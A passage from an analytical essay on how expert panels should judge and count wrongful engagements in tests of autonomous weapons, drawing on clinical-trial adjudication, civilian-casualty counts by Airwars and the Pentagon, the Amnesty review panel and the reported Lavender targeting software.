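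These committees overturn many verdicts. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) describes ADVANCE, a trial of treatments for 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors at 215 centres reported that 2,443 patients had suffered at least one of the outcomes being counted. The committee confirmed 2,077 of them and added 48. Yet the estimated reduction in risk from the blood pressure treatment was almost the same, at 8 per cent on the doctors' count and 9 per cent on the committee's.

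In *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) pooled 47 trials and found no difference on average between treatment effects based on committees' verdicts and those based on local doctors' verdicts. The ratio of the two estimates was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04, according to *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues suggest that committees may matter most when the local doctors know who received which treatment and mistakes are likely.

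Weapons testers have more need of a panel than drug trials do. A drug trial compares two groups of patients, so if doctors overcount strokes equally in both, the errors largely cancel out. An army wants to know how often one weapon uses force wrongfully, and nothing cancels the errors in that figure. The ADVANCE committee cut the count of affected patients by 13 per cent, which is a large change for anyone who needs the count itself. *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review* reports a similar pattern in 23 trials of blood cancer treatments. When local doctors judged the outcomes instead of blinded outsiders, the odds that a patient was recorded as responding to treatment were 23 per cent higher in the experimental group and 30 per cent higher in the control group, but the comparison between the groups stayed almost the same.

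### When the committee may be wrong

A committee's count isn't necessarily closer to the truth. In *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (2024), Wandel, Desai and colleagues studied seven trials run by the drug company Novartis, which employs several of the researchers. The committees confirmed between 88 and 99 per cent of the cardiovascular deaths that doctors reported, but only 62 to 88 per cent of the hospital stays for heart failure.

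Patients whose reported hospital stay the committee had rejected were about as likely to die afterwards as those whose stay it had confirmed. In the PARADIGM-HF trial, 36.4 per cent of patients with a rejected stay died, compared with 36.7 per cent of those with a confirmed stay and 14.2 per cent of those with no reported stay. This may be partly because any hospital stay is a bad sign in such patients. But many of the rejected cases were probably real. In PARAGON-HF, another of the trials, nearly 92 per cent of the rejections were due to inadequate documents.

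A weapons panel that labelled engagements "not wrongful" when the records were too sparse to judge them would reward a developer for keeping poor logs. The panel needs a separate label for these cases, such as "cannot be determined", and the test's rules should limit how many engagements may receive it.

PARAGON-HF also shows that using a committee can affect the result in a close case. The drug's benefit was borderline on the committee's count but statistically significant on the local doctors' count. Similarly, whether a weapon near its pass mark passes could depend on who labels the outcomes.

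The most bitterly disputed case is the PLATO trial, which compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues obtained the adjudication committee's records after suing the FDA, and analysed them in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (2025). The committee had disagreed with the local doctors on 211 of the 1,878 events that decided the trial. By the researchers' count, its decisions favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these cases and clopidogrel in 72. They argue that without the committee, ticagrelor's benefit would not have been statistically significant.

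The critics are hardly neutral. BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial for top-selling anti-platelet drug* reports that Serebruany has attacked the trial for years, and that his co-author Thomas Marciniak recommended against approving ticagrelor when he worked at the FDA. Their statistics are also shaky. They claim that chance would produce such a split once in about 485 trillion trials, but 211 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about once in 200,000 attempts. That is still too rare to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove bias, because the local doctors' mistakes may have been uneven to begin with. Across all types of event, including bleeding, the disagreements were nearly balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel.

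Weapons testers can make such a dispute easier to settle by recording every verdict the panel changes and the direction of each change. Totals for all engagements alone could hide a bias that appears only in the few that decide whether the weapon passes.

### Who sits on the panel

The experiments on lethal force suggest that a panel's membership affects the failure rate it reports. American experts accepted more civilian deaths than others did, and people with combat experience were less swayed by outcomes. Each profession also knows things the others may not. A lawyer knows what the rules require, and an officer knows what a crew can check in 40 seconds. Someone who has investigated civilian deaths may recognise that a crowd around a stranded fuel truck could be villagers.

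Including both soldiers and outsiders on the panel could also help both groups accept its labels. Nasu warns that armies lose confidence in the law when outside reviewers judge their conduct by standards that soldiers do not recognise. Labels from a panel of human rights lawyers might therefore have little influence on an army, while those from the army's own officers would persuade few people outside it.

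One workable design is a pool of 12 judges: four officers with experience of approving strikes, four specialists in humanitarian law and four investigators of civilian harm. At least half would come from countries that neither make nor plan to buy the weapon. Three judges, one picked at random from each profession, would label each engagement, so that the failure rate would not depend on whether a difficult case happened to go to three lawyers. Engineers could explain the logs but would have no vote.

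Some officers will object that the law refers to a reasonable *commander*, so only commanders should vote. A test could adopt that rule. If the panel records each judge's profession next to the verdict, anyone who prefers the rule can count only the officers' votes.

Neither the developer nor the office buying the weapon should appoint the judges, because both usually want it to pass. A national audit office could appoint them for fixed terms, with pay that does not depend on their verdicts. The developer could object to a judge for a stated reason, such as a past job with a competitor, but could not propose a replacement. Critics of the PLATO trial complain, among other things, that the drug's sponsor helped select the committee.

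### From record to label

Before the test starts, the panel's charter should fix the reading of the law, the required certainty and the rule for disagreements. The judges could then work in this order:

1. Staff who have no vote prepare the record. They remove the weapon's name, its own explanation of the shot, and the outcome.
2. Two judges read the record separately. They note what the attackers knew and which checks were open to them before they consider any legal question.
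3. Each judge gives a verdict on distinction, precautions and proportionality, with a sentence or two of reasons that cite entries in the record.
4. If the overall verdicts differ, the third judge reads the same record without seeing them.
5. The three meet only after all their verdicts are locked, and the panel keeps the original verdicts whatever happens in the discussion.

Clinical trials handle the last two steps differently. In the trials that Wandel and colleagues studied, two experts judged each case independently, the whole committee discussed any disagreement, and the chair broke ties. In the plan for an aspirin trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss each case to try to reach agreement, and the chair decides if they can't. Letting the chair decide is quick, but one person then settles the hardest cases, and in a weapons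 test those cases could determine the result.

How much the staff condense the record also matters. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports on a stroke trial in which outside assessors rated patients' disability from recorded interviews and disagreed with the local rating in 25.8 per cent of cases. In an earlier trial, where a committee read one investigator's written report of each interview, the figure was 10.6 per cent. A written report probably leaves less room for different interpretations because its writer has already interpreted parts of the interview. A summary of a weapon's logs would have the same effect, so judges should have the original images and data, with the summary as a guide.

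The way judges label cases also changes over months of work. To check for this, staff can mix in *seeded cases*, records whose correct label is clear under every reading of the law that the test allows. A judge with a sensitivity of 80 per cent who receives 20 wrongful seeded cases a month should catch about 16, and would catch 11 or fewer by chance only about one month in 100. A score that low is a good reason to pause and retrain the judge. The seeded cases don't count towards the failure rate.

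Seeded cases are much worse at revealing a small rise in false alarms, but the judges' ordinary work can help reveal one. A judge with 99 per cent specificity who reads 5,000 records should mark about 50 as wrongful, nearly all of them false alarms. If that number doubles while colleagues reading similar records still mark about 50, the judge has probably become stricter.

Because seeded cases have to be clear, they test attention more than judgement. Staff can partly test judgement by giving judges some hard cases they labelled a few months earlier, with names and places changed. Seltzer and colleagues say a proper measure of a committee's quality still needs to be developed, so weapons testers have no finished method to copy from medicine.

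### How three judges can beat one

Suppose each judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and that they make their mistakes independently. For a majority of three to mislabel a lawful engagement, at least two must be wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

The panel's specificity is therefore about 99.97 per cent. The same calculation for wrongful actions gives 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, a sensitivity of about 90 per cent. The table shows the results of several voting rules for 100,000 engagements, ten of them truly wrongful.

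| Rule for labelling an engagement wrongful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongful actions found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 80% | 99% | 8 | 1,000 |
| Any one of three judges | 99.2% | 97.03% | 9.9 | 2,970 |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 99.97% | 9.0 | 30 |
| All three | 51.2% | 99.9999% | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| At least three of five | 94.2% | 99.999% | 9.4 | 1 |

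Requiring all three judges to agree before labelling an engagement a failure nearly eliminates false alarms but misses half the failures, which would suit a developer. The panel finds almost every failure if one judge's flag is enough, but it also raises thousands of false alarms. Majority voting misses fewer failures and raises fewer false alarms than a single judge. It needs a third judge only when the first two disagree, so 100,000 engagements take about 202,000 readings instead of 300,000.

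When failures are as rare as one in 10,000, using five independent judges instead of three is well worth it, since it cuts the false alarms from 30 to one. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, conclude that more than three assessors generally add little benefit, but they simulated trials in which about half the patients had the outcome.

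All these gains depend on the judges' independence. In one of Kahan and colleagues' simulations, each assessor was wrong 20 per cent of the time. When their verdicts were only weakly correlated, using three assessors instead of one raised the chance of detecting a drug's real effect from 40.1 to 55.9 per cent. When the verdicts were strongly correlated, the chance rose only from 39.6 to 39.7 per cent.

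For rare failures, even a little dependence does great damage. Suppose all the judges attend the same briefing, where an engineer tells them that a long dark shape on a person's back is nearly always a rifle. As a result, in one engagement out of ten they all give whatever answer any one of them would have given alone. In the other nine they judge independently. The majority's false alarms rise from 30 to about 127:

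100,000 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.000298) ≈ 127

If the three judges act as a single judge in half the engagements, they produce about 515 false alarms. If they do so in every engagement, they produce 1,000, as many as one judge would. Adding two more judges hardly helps, because a panel of five that acts as a single judge in one engagement in ten would still produce about 101.

A charter is also a shared briefing, but judges who apply its reading of the law make no error, because they are following the reference standard. The rifle briefing is different because it tells judges how to interpret the evidence. Testers should therefore give judges common written rules but no common interpretation of the images, and should keep the developer's staff out of the judges' training.

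Discussion can also make judges less independent. Kahan and colleagues point out that a good discussion may correct mistakes, but a dominant member may sway the others so that several votes reflect one person's judgment. Locking each judge's verdict before the panel meets preserves the independent votes in either case.

### The engagements nobody reviews

Having a panel review every engagement is expensive and slow. Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate of more than £2,000 for each event that a committee reclassifies. At ten minutes a record, the 202,000 readings would take one judge about 17 years of full-time work. Most testers will therefore want software to flag suspicious engagements and have the panel read only those.

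If a panel reviews only the actions that software flags, a wrongful action is counted only when both the software and the panel identify it. If the software flags 80 per cent of wrongful actions and the panel recognises 90 per cent of those, the test finds only 72 per cent. Kahan and colleagues warn against the equivalent practice in medicine, where committees often review only the cases that local doctors report. They also see a contradiction in trusting local doctors' judgement that no event occurred but not their judgement that one did.

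The number of missed cases can be large. The ADVANCE committee classified 542 deaths as cardiovascular, including 95 that local doctors had attributed to other or unknown causes. The committee found these 95 because it reviewed every death, whatever cause the local doctors had given.

The panel has to sample the engagements that software did not flag, even though reviewing only flagged engagements prevents most false alarms when a weapon rarely fails. Suppose software flags 400 of 100,000 simulated engagements. The panel reviews all 400 and a random 2,000 of the other 99,600, and finds no failures among the 2,000. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate in the unflagged group is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 per cent, so the 97,600 engagements that nobody reviewed could still include about 150 wrongful actions.

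If the panel found 12 wrongful actions among the flagged engagements, the developer could report 1.2 failures in 10,000. Even if the panel makes no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 16 in 10,000. If the panel recognises only 90 per cent of wrongful actions, the number of wrongful actions that could be missing from the count rises from about 150 to about 165.

A larger sample would lower the number of possible hidden failures, but only slowly. The panel would have to read about 26,000 of the unflagged engagements to bring that number down to ten, and 95 per cent of all unflagged engagements to rule out even one.

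It is usually better to remove engagements that cannot be failures before drawing the sample. A weapon that did not fire cannot have committed a wrongful lethal action. Kahan and colleagues suggest a similar approach for trials, in which local doctors would forward every case they cannot definitely rule out. Suppose the weapon fired in only 8,000 of the 99,600 unflagged engagements. If the panel draws its 2,000 from those 8,000 and finds no failure, the upper limit on missed failures falls from about 150 to about ten for the same amount of work. This requires a trustworthy record of when the weapon fired, and wrongful failures to act would need a separate sample.

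The developer should not write the rules for flagging. Seltzer and colleagues advise clinical researchers to search widely, using warning signs such as laboratory results and prescriptions as well as doctors' reports. A weapons test could flag every shot near a civilian, every shot for which the weapon's certainty was close to the required level, and every target that the weapon lost and found again.

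### Panels that have judged real conduct

In August 2022 Amnesty International accused Ukrainian forces of breaking humanitarian law by basing themselves in populated areas, including in schools and hospitals. After a public outcry, it asked five legal scholars to review the accusation, which they did in *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release* (Gillard, Heller and colleagues, 2023).

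The panel accepted Amnesty's main factual finding that Ukrainian soldiers had operated close to civilians. Amnesty's researchers had documented at least 42 cases in 19 towns and villages. But the law requires defenders to keep their forces away from civilians only as far as feasible, and Amnesty didn't know why the soldiers were there. They might have needed a particular angle of fire, a clear line of sight for radar, or a building with water and electricity. The panel unanimously concluded that Amnesty could have written that Ukraine "could or might have violated" the law, but had too little evidence to write that it did.

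A panel that had to choose between "wrongful" and "not wrongful" could not have reached this conclusion. The report also shows the value of a charter. Amnesty had no internal document setting out what counts as a breach of this rule. Gillard and colleagues think such a document could have helped Amnesty's researchers. With it, the researchers might have seen earlier that they needed the army's reasons.

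The panel was less independent than a weapons panel should be. Amnesty appointed its members, set the questions it had to answer, sat in on every interview and commented on a draft. The report was still unflattering, and the panel says that Amnesty's representative did not try to shape the questions it asked. The panel also partly addressed two issues that Amnesty had excluded, because it could not do its work properly otherwise. But it could not check the facts on the ground or be certain that it had received every relevant email. A weapons panel should be able to retrieve the original logs itself and have engagements rerun.

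In *The Expert Panel's Review of Amnesty International's Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt, who knows all five panel members, calls their report a model of objectivity. When Amnesty formed the panel, he slightly regretted that it did not have more military experience, but he found its conclusions on military matters sound. He was much more critical of Amnesty for not publishing the report. The panel finished it on 2 February 2023, and the public learned about it from The New York Times in late April. A weapons panel's charter should set a publication date before anyone knows the result.

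Armies will say that publication helps the enemy. Amnesty gave a similar reason for leaving detail out of its accusation, but the panel was not entirely persuaded, because Amnesty could have discussed the soldiers' alternatives without giving coordinates. A weapons panel can likewise publish its reasons without revealing a sensor's range. Foreign judges may not be allowed to see secret files, but in a simulation testers can often show them the scripted facts and the operator's screen without explaining how the sensor works.

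Military boards that assess reports of civilian casualties can see targeting files and drone footage that outsiders can't, but their members belong to the force they are assessing. US commands typically ask whether a report is "credible", meaning that one of their strikes more likely than not harmed civilians. This finding doesn't establish whether the strike was lawful. The boards also start mainly from reports, so they may never assess a strike that nobody reports. Testers can use a board's findings to fill in the harm field of a record, but should not copy them into the legal verdict.

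Separate panels may not agree on the facts. After the US attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military, NATO, the UN mission in Afghanistan and the charity all investigated. Seven months later, after four reports, they still disagreed about basic facts, including the attack's timing. A single panel with access to both the military's files and the survivors would have had a better chance of settling at least the timing.

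### Does a panel manufacture agreement?

If two judges call an attack wrongful and one does not, a majority rule produces the label "wrongful", and a reader who sees only the label can't tell that anyone disagreed. Discussion can hide even more disagreement, because the dissenting judge may give way to a senior colleague. On this view, a panel hides a legal dispute without finding the right answer.

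This is a fair criticism of any panel that publishes only its final labels, but discussion should resolve some disagreements. Suppose a panel reviews the 400 flagged engagements and the sample of 2,000, and its first two judges disagree on 50 of them. In 30 of those, a judge misread a time or overlooked a frame, and accepts the correction when a colleague points it out. In the other 20, everyone agrees on what happened but not on whether a second pass over the target was feasible. Discussion has corrected the 30 mistakes, but it would be more suspicious if it also produced agreement on the other 20.

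The panel's charter can treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about the law or about what was reasonable. Judges could change their verdicts after the discussion only by citing something in the record that they had misread or missed. If they still disagreed about the law or about what was reasonable, the label would be "disputed", regardless of the vote. A majority vote would settle only the factual disagreements that remained after the discussion.

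This rule has a drawback, because a judge may honestly change their mind after hearing a good legal argument. The panel can record the second opinion next to the first without changing the label. If many judges change their minds in the same way, the charter is probably unclear on that point. Whoever wrote it should then clarify it and have the panel rejudge all the affected engagements.

A panel may be unanimous partly because of the question it was asked. Amnesty asked its five scholars whether its legal analysis fell within an acceptable range and whether its evidence was sufficient. They could all answer without deciding whether Ukraine had broken the law. If they had been given the army's reasons and asked to decide whether it had, they might have disagreed. A weapons panel should therefore publish the exact question its judges answered along with their votes.

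## Why do evaluators report different failure counts, and how should the difference be shown?

The US-led Coalition against Islamic State has confirmed that its actions in Iraq and Syria killed 1,475 civilians. Airwars, a British non-profit that tracks reports of civilian harm, estimates that the same actions killed between 8,264 and 13,360, roughly six to nine times as many. Both figures appear in Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*.

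Neither figure is a count of wrongful attacks, but the reasons they differ also apply to weapons tests. Evaluators may detect different events, blame different forces for them, disagree about which of the dead were civilians, apply different laws or definitions, or require different amounts of proof.

### Which events, and whose bombs?

Most of the gap between the Airwars and Coalition death counts in Iraq and Syria comes from the number of incidents each accepts. Airwars bases its estimate on 1,561 incidents, about four times the Coalition's 368. The average number of deaths per incident differs less, at four for the Coalition and between five and nine for Airwars.

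Airwars looks for incidents in local news and social media, while armed forces tend to accept the cases that their aircraft filmed. Airwars' *US Military assessments of civilian harm* (2019) reports that most of the civilians harmed in Mosul and Raqqa were inside buildings that collapsed on them, where no aircraft could see them. A Pentagon review found that outside sources had alerted the Coalition to 58 per cent of the civilian deaths and injuries it accepted. As far as Airwars knew, the Coalition had sent investigators to only one site during the war.

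The failure count also depends on how far an investigator searches. The New York Times reported that the Coalition looked for its own strikes within 50 metres of a reported death. Airwars points out that the absolute safe distance from one common 500-pound bomb is 584 metres.

Airwars may also count too many deaths. It concedes that it often can't verify local claims any further. The Pentagon has flight plans and intelligence that outsiders lack, and it argues that media reports alone can be incomplete or wrong. This objection is reasonable for individual cases, but it can't account for deaths that the Coalition never assessed.

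The Coalition, as quoted in Airwars' *Methodology*, uses "strike" for both one bomb on one vehicle and dozens of bombs from several aircraft on a group of buildings. A failure rate per strike would therefore depend on how the Coalition grouped its bombs, so a test needs a fixed definition of an engagement.

After finding an incident, an evaluator has to decide who caused it. Airwars grades each incident partly on this question:

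| Airwars' grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | A force has accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources report the harm and a force probably acted nearby | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Sources blame more than one force | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another force was probably responsible, or probably no civilian was harmed | 229 | 693–1,076 |

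Airwars leaves the contested incidents out of its main estimate. If the Coalition caused all of them, the estimate would nearly double, to between 16,143 and 25,944.

Some differences over cause come only from how deaths are counted. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* covers deaths from US-operated weapons, even if another country's soldier guided the bomb. The Coalition does not divide the casualties it reports by country. Testers need a similar convention for attributing deaths when an autonomous weapon and a human crew fire at the same street, or when one drone finds a target and another attacks it.

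### Yemen in 2025

The United States bombed Yemen from March to May 2025 in a campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. The Department of War counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three attacks. Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group that visited several of the sites, counts 208 killed and 341 injured, according to Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. Middle East Eye (2025) reported that Airwars documented at least 224 deaths.

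The largest of the three attacks hit the fuel port of Ras Isa on 17 April, and the two casualty counts for it almost match. The Pentagon reports 80 killed and 171 injured. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2025) gives 84 to 90 killed and 150 to 171 injured. Airwars' minimum death count for all incidents exceeds the Pentagon's total by 71, and Ras Isa explains only a few of those deaths. Much of the rest may come from 15 other incidents that the Pentagon was still assessing in February 2026.

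Airwars' range for Ras Isa shows how uncertainty about a single person affects a count. Its researchers identified 83 of the dead by name from tributes that relatives and colleagues had posted online. One collage showed a boy under a name that appeared nowhere else. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* explains that he might have been a third child from a family that had lost two, so the researchers added him to the upper figure but not the lower one. They did the same with a worker whose name may have been another spelling of one already on the list.

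Counts also depend on when they were made. Airwars published its assessment of Ras Isa in May 2025. The Pentagon did not acknowledge that the campaign had killed civilians until its August 2026 report to Congress, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. A comparison in the summer of 2025 would therefore have shown dozens of deaths reported by Airwars and none acknowledged by the Pentagon. A count can also be revised years after a strike. In 2025, US Africa Command re-examined footage of a 2018 airstrike in Somalia and added a teenage boy to the two civilians it had already acknowledged.

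Clerical errors can change a count as much as real disagreements do. For the attack near Saada, the Department of War's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The table is consistent with the published total of 153 killed. If the text were right, the total would be 132.

### Who is a civilian, and under which law?

The Pentagon and Airwars define a civilian casualty in nearly the same way, and both exclude people who were taking part in the fighting. Their counts can still differ because someone has to decide who was taking part. Islamic State's fighters, for example, often had no uniform and some fought only part-time, according to an article in The Conversation on why Britain acknowledged killing just one civilian in its air campaign in Iraq and Syria. The article suggests that vague definitions help explain that figure.

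One evaluator can report no civilian deaths where another reports many. The Department of War found no civilian casualties in its 2025 operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, where US forces had begun attacking boats that the government said belonged to "narco-terrorists". Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* refers to reports of nearly 200 civilians killed in such attacks, though over a longer period. The Pentagon's definition covers only "civilians who are protected as such", so the count depends on two legal questions that better footage of the boats would not settle: whether the people aboard had that protection, and whether the law of war applied to the attacks at all.

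The dispute over Ras Isa is about whether the port was a lawful target. The US military said it attacked the port to weaken the Houthis' "economic source of power". The United States reads Article 52's "effective contribution to military action" widely enough to include economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, while the ICRC and many other lawyers do not. On the narrower reading, if the port only earned the Houthis money, it was a civilian object and the attack was wrongful regardless of how many people died. On the wider reading, a judge would still have to decide whether about 80 deaths were excessive. Two panels could therefore agree on who died but count different numbers of wrongful attacks.

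### How much proof?

Criminal courts convict only if the evidence proves guilt *beyond reasonable doubt*, leaving no other reasonable explanation. The Department of War asks whether it is *more likely than not* that its operation harmed civilians. In practice, assessors need some reason to believe it did and no stronger reason to believe it didn't. UN fact-finding missions, including the one that examined the Minab school strike, usually look for *reasonable grounds to believe* that something happened. This means roughly enough reliable information to persuade a sensible person. Lawyers generally treat it as the lowest of the three standards.

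None of these standards comes with an agreed percentage, except that "more likely than not" implies more than 50. Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable grounds require a 35 per cent chance and proof beyond reasonable doubt requires 95. An evaluator has 100 reports of wrongful attacks and can somehow say how likely each one is to be true:

| Reports | Chance that each is true | Counted on reasonable grounds | Counted as more likely than not | Counted beyond reasonable doubt |
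|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 70% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **80** | **40** | **10** |

The same evidence gives a count of 10, 40 or 80, depending on the standard of proof. The best estimate of how many reports are true is about 49, which is the sum of each report's probability of being true. A standard of proof is meant for deciding whether to believe a single report, not for adding reports up. In the terms used for judges' errors, a stricter standard raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

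Evaluators also apply their standards to different questions. The Pentagon asks whether civilians were harmed, a UN mission may ask whether someone committed a war crime, and a court asks whether a particular defendant did. A court's lower count may therefore reflect a narrower question as well as a higher standard.

How evaluators classify reports with too little evidence can matter as much as the standard of evidence they use. Airwars found that the Coalition had dismissed 27 per cent of its "non-credible" reports because they lacked enough information about the time and place. Those reports may have been true, but the label grouped them with reports that the Coalition had grounds to disbelieve.

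### What was Lavender's 10 per cent?

A single error rate can hide all these problems. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described software that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. People approved the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people. The officers said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the software 90 per cent accurate.

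The one-in-ten figure is the share of marks that were wrong, not the share of strikes that hit the wrong person. It includes wrong marks that led to no attack, and it treats a correct mark as a success even if the attack then killed the man's family, although the sources said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The figure also leaves out militants whom the software failed to mark.

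The checkers' criterion is also unclear. +972 Magazine describes the 90 per cent as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but the other 10 per cent as people who were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The sources said Lavender mistakenly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

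The reference standard was the army's own classification, which reportedly changed. One officer said that the army sometimes broadened its definition of a Hamas operative to include police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the data used to train the software had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and accepted 270 as operatives, but 30 of the 270 were civil defence workers. Someone who counted only fighters would accept 240, and the error rate for the same 300 people would double from 10 to 20 per cent. Neither rate would be the share of unlawful targets, since lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group may be attacked. Human Rights Watch (2024) objects more broadly that the software's grounds for suspicion come from patterns in surveillance data and not from humanitarian law.

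Even by the army's own definition, the error rate may not have stayed at 10 per cent. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and one said they lowered it on days without enough targets. People with lower scores are presumably more likely to be marked by mistake, so a sample checked at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate for strikes approved at another.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said the system the reporters described was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. If so, the 10 per cent figure describes an early stage of the work, and later checks could have removed many of the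 errors. The reply gives no error rate for targets that passed those checks.

The sources said that the check often took 20 seconds and that the officer only made sure the target was a man. Such a check would catch women marked by mistake but no civilian men. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), a war crimes researcher suggests that the IDF was describing how the process was supposed to work, while the sources were describing how officers actually used it. A former military lawyer replied to him that unnamed sources deserve much more caution. Outsiders could settle much of this if they had the sample, the threshold, the definition the checkers used and the number of marked people whom analysts later rejected.

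### Showing the disagreement

An evaluator who publishes one number hides all of this. The simplest remedy is to publish several counts, as Airwars does with its grades. Readers can then leave out the "weak" incidents if they distrust single-source claims, or add the contested ones if they think the Coalition caused most of them.

Another option is a separate category for disputed cases. The Pentagon's 2018 review proposed replacing "credible" and "non-credible" with "confirmed", "disputed" and "rejected". Airwars agreed that two categories were too few, but objected that "disputed" did not fit the many reports with too little information to assess and that "rejected" sounded final. It preferred "confirmed", "non-credible" and "unconfirmed", with "open" for cases still under assessment.

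A weapons test can keep the label "disputed" if it is used only when judges had enough information and still disagreed. Each disputed label should also include the reason for the disagreement. Airwars' "contested" incidents are disputes over who dropped the bomb, but most disputes in a simulated test will be about status, law or proof, because the logs record who fired.

Testers can also count each attack by the share of judges who call it wrongful. If three of five judges do, the attack adds 0.6 to the total. The total is then the average number of attacks that a judge called wrongful. This method keeps information that a majority vote discards, but the total alone can mislead. It is ten if all five judges call the same ten attacks wrongful, and also ten if 50 attacks are each called wrongful by only one judge.

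Testers can report *bounds* on the failure count instead of choosing between the judges. They get the lowest possible count by treating every disputed engagement as not wrongful, and the highest by treating every one as wrongful.

### Ten thousand engagements, five judges

Suppose five judges label all 10,000 engagements in a test and vote as follows:

| Votes for "wrongful" | Engagements | Engagements with at least this many votes |
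|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 | 17 |
| 0 | 9,983 | 10,000 |

The buyer will accept at most 8 wrongful lethal actions in 10,000 engagements. The weapon passes if the whole 95 per cent interval for its failure rate is below that limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

| An engagement counts as wrongful if | Count | 95% interval per 10,000 | Result |
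|---|---|---|---|
| All five judges say so | 2 | 0.2–7.2 | Pass |
| At least three say so | 9 | 4.1–17.1 | Undecided |
| At least one says so | 17 | 9.9–27.2 | Fail |

Each row uses the same weapon, records and votes, and a larger test would not make the results agree. With 100 times as many engagements and the same proportions, the weapon would fail under the majority rule, with an interval of about 8.4 to 9.6, but would still pass comfortably if the buyer required unanimity.

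A single changed vote could undo the pass. Two engagements have four votes each, and if the dissenting judge in either one changed sides, the unanimous count would rise to three, the interval would reach 8.8, and the result would be undecided. Requiring unanimity also misses more failures with five judges than with three. If each judge independently recognises 80 per cent of wrongful actions, all five will recognise only about a third of them, which raises the upper limit from 7.2 to about 22.

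The "fail" has the opposite weakness, because some of the six lone votes may be mistakes. Five judges who each read 10,000 records would produce about five lone votes if each wrongly marked just one lawful engagement in 10,000. If judges reread the records and withdrew three of the six lone votes, the count would fall to 14 and the result would again be undecided.

The vote shares add up to 8.6, slightly above the limit. If "disputed" means any disagreement, the bounds are 2 and 17. If a case needs more than one dissenter to be disputed, four engagements are wrongful and seven are disputed, so the bounds narrow to 4 and 11. The intervals around these two bounds are about 1.1 to 10.2 and 5.5 to 19.7. Both include the limit, so the result is undecided at either bound. Testers therefore have to define "disputed" as carefully as "wrongful".

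Recording why the judges disagreed can narrow the bounds in a more useful way. Suppose six of the 15 disputed engagements were shots at members of an armed group who only cooked for it. The judges agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the law allows attacks on such people. An army whose law permits these attacks can count all six as not wrongful, which leaves bounds of 2 and 11. A country that takes the ICRC's view that these attacks are unlawful can count all six as wrongful, which gives bounds of 8 and 17. Each can see which part of its result depends on its reading of the law.

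### Who should choose the rule?

A developer who could choose the rule after seeing these votes would count a failure only when the judges were unanimous, while an opponent of the weapon would count one whenever any judge reported it. Both could defend their choice. Requiring unanimity prevents one eccentric judge from failing a sound weapon, but a lone judge may be the only one who noticed the child in the picture. The same reasons would apply if the rule were chosen before the test, but nobody would yet know which result each rule would produce.

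The judges shouldn't choose the rule either, though they can explain what each rule is likely to miss. Their job is to decide whether an attack was wrongful. Choosing the rule means deciding how much risk of approving a dangerous weapon to accept in order to avoid rejecting a good one, and rejection can also lead to deaths if the army keeps using something worse. That is a political decision, so a minister who answers to parliament for the weapon's use should make it in public. An independent audit office should confirm that the rule was fixed before the first engagement. The minister may want the weapon too, so the full table of votes should be published whatever the result.

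A majority rule is a reasonable default if the buyer treats "undecided" as a reason not to field the weapon yet. The benefit of the doubt that courts give a defendant does not justify requiring unanimity here, because the people at risk from a wrong approval are those the weapon may later kill.

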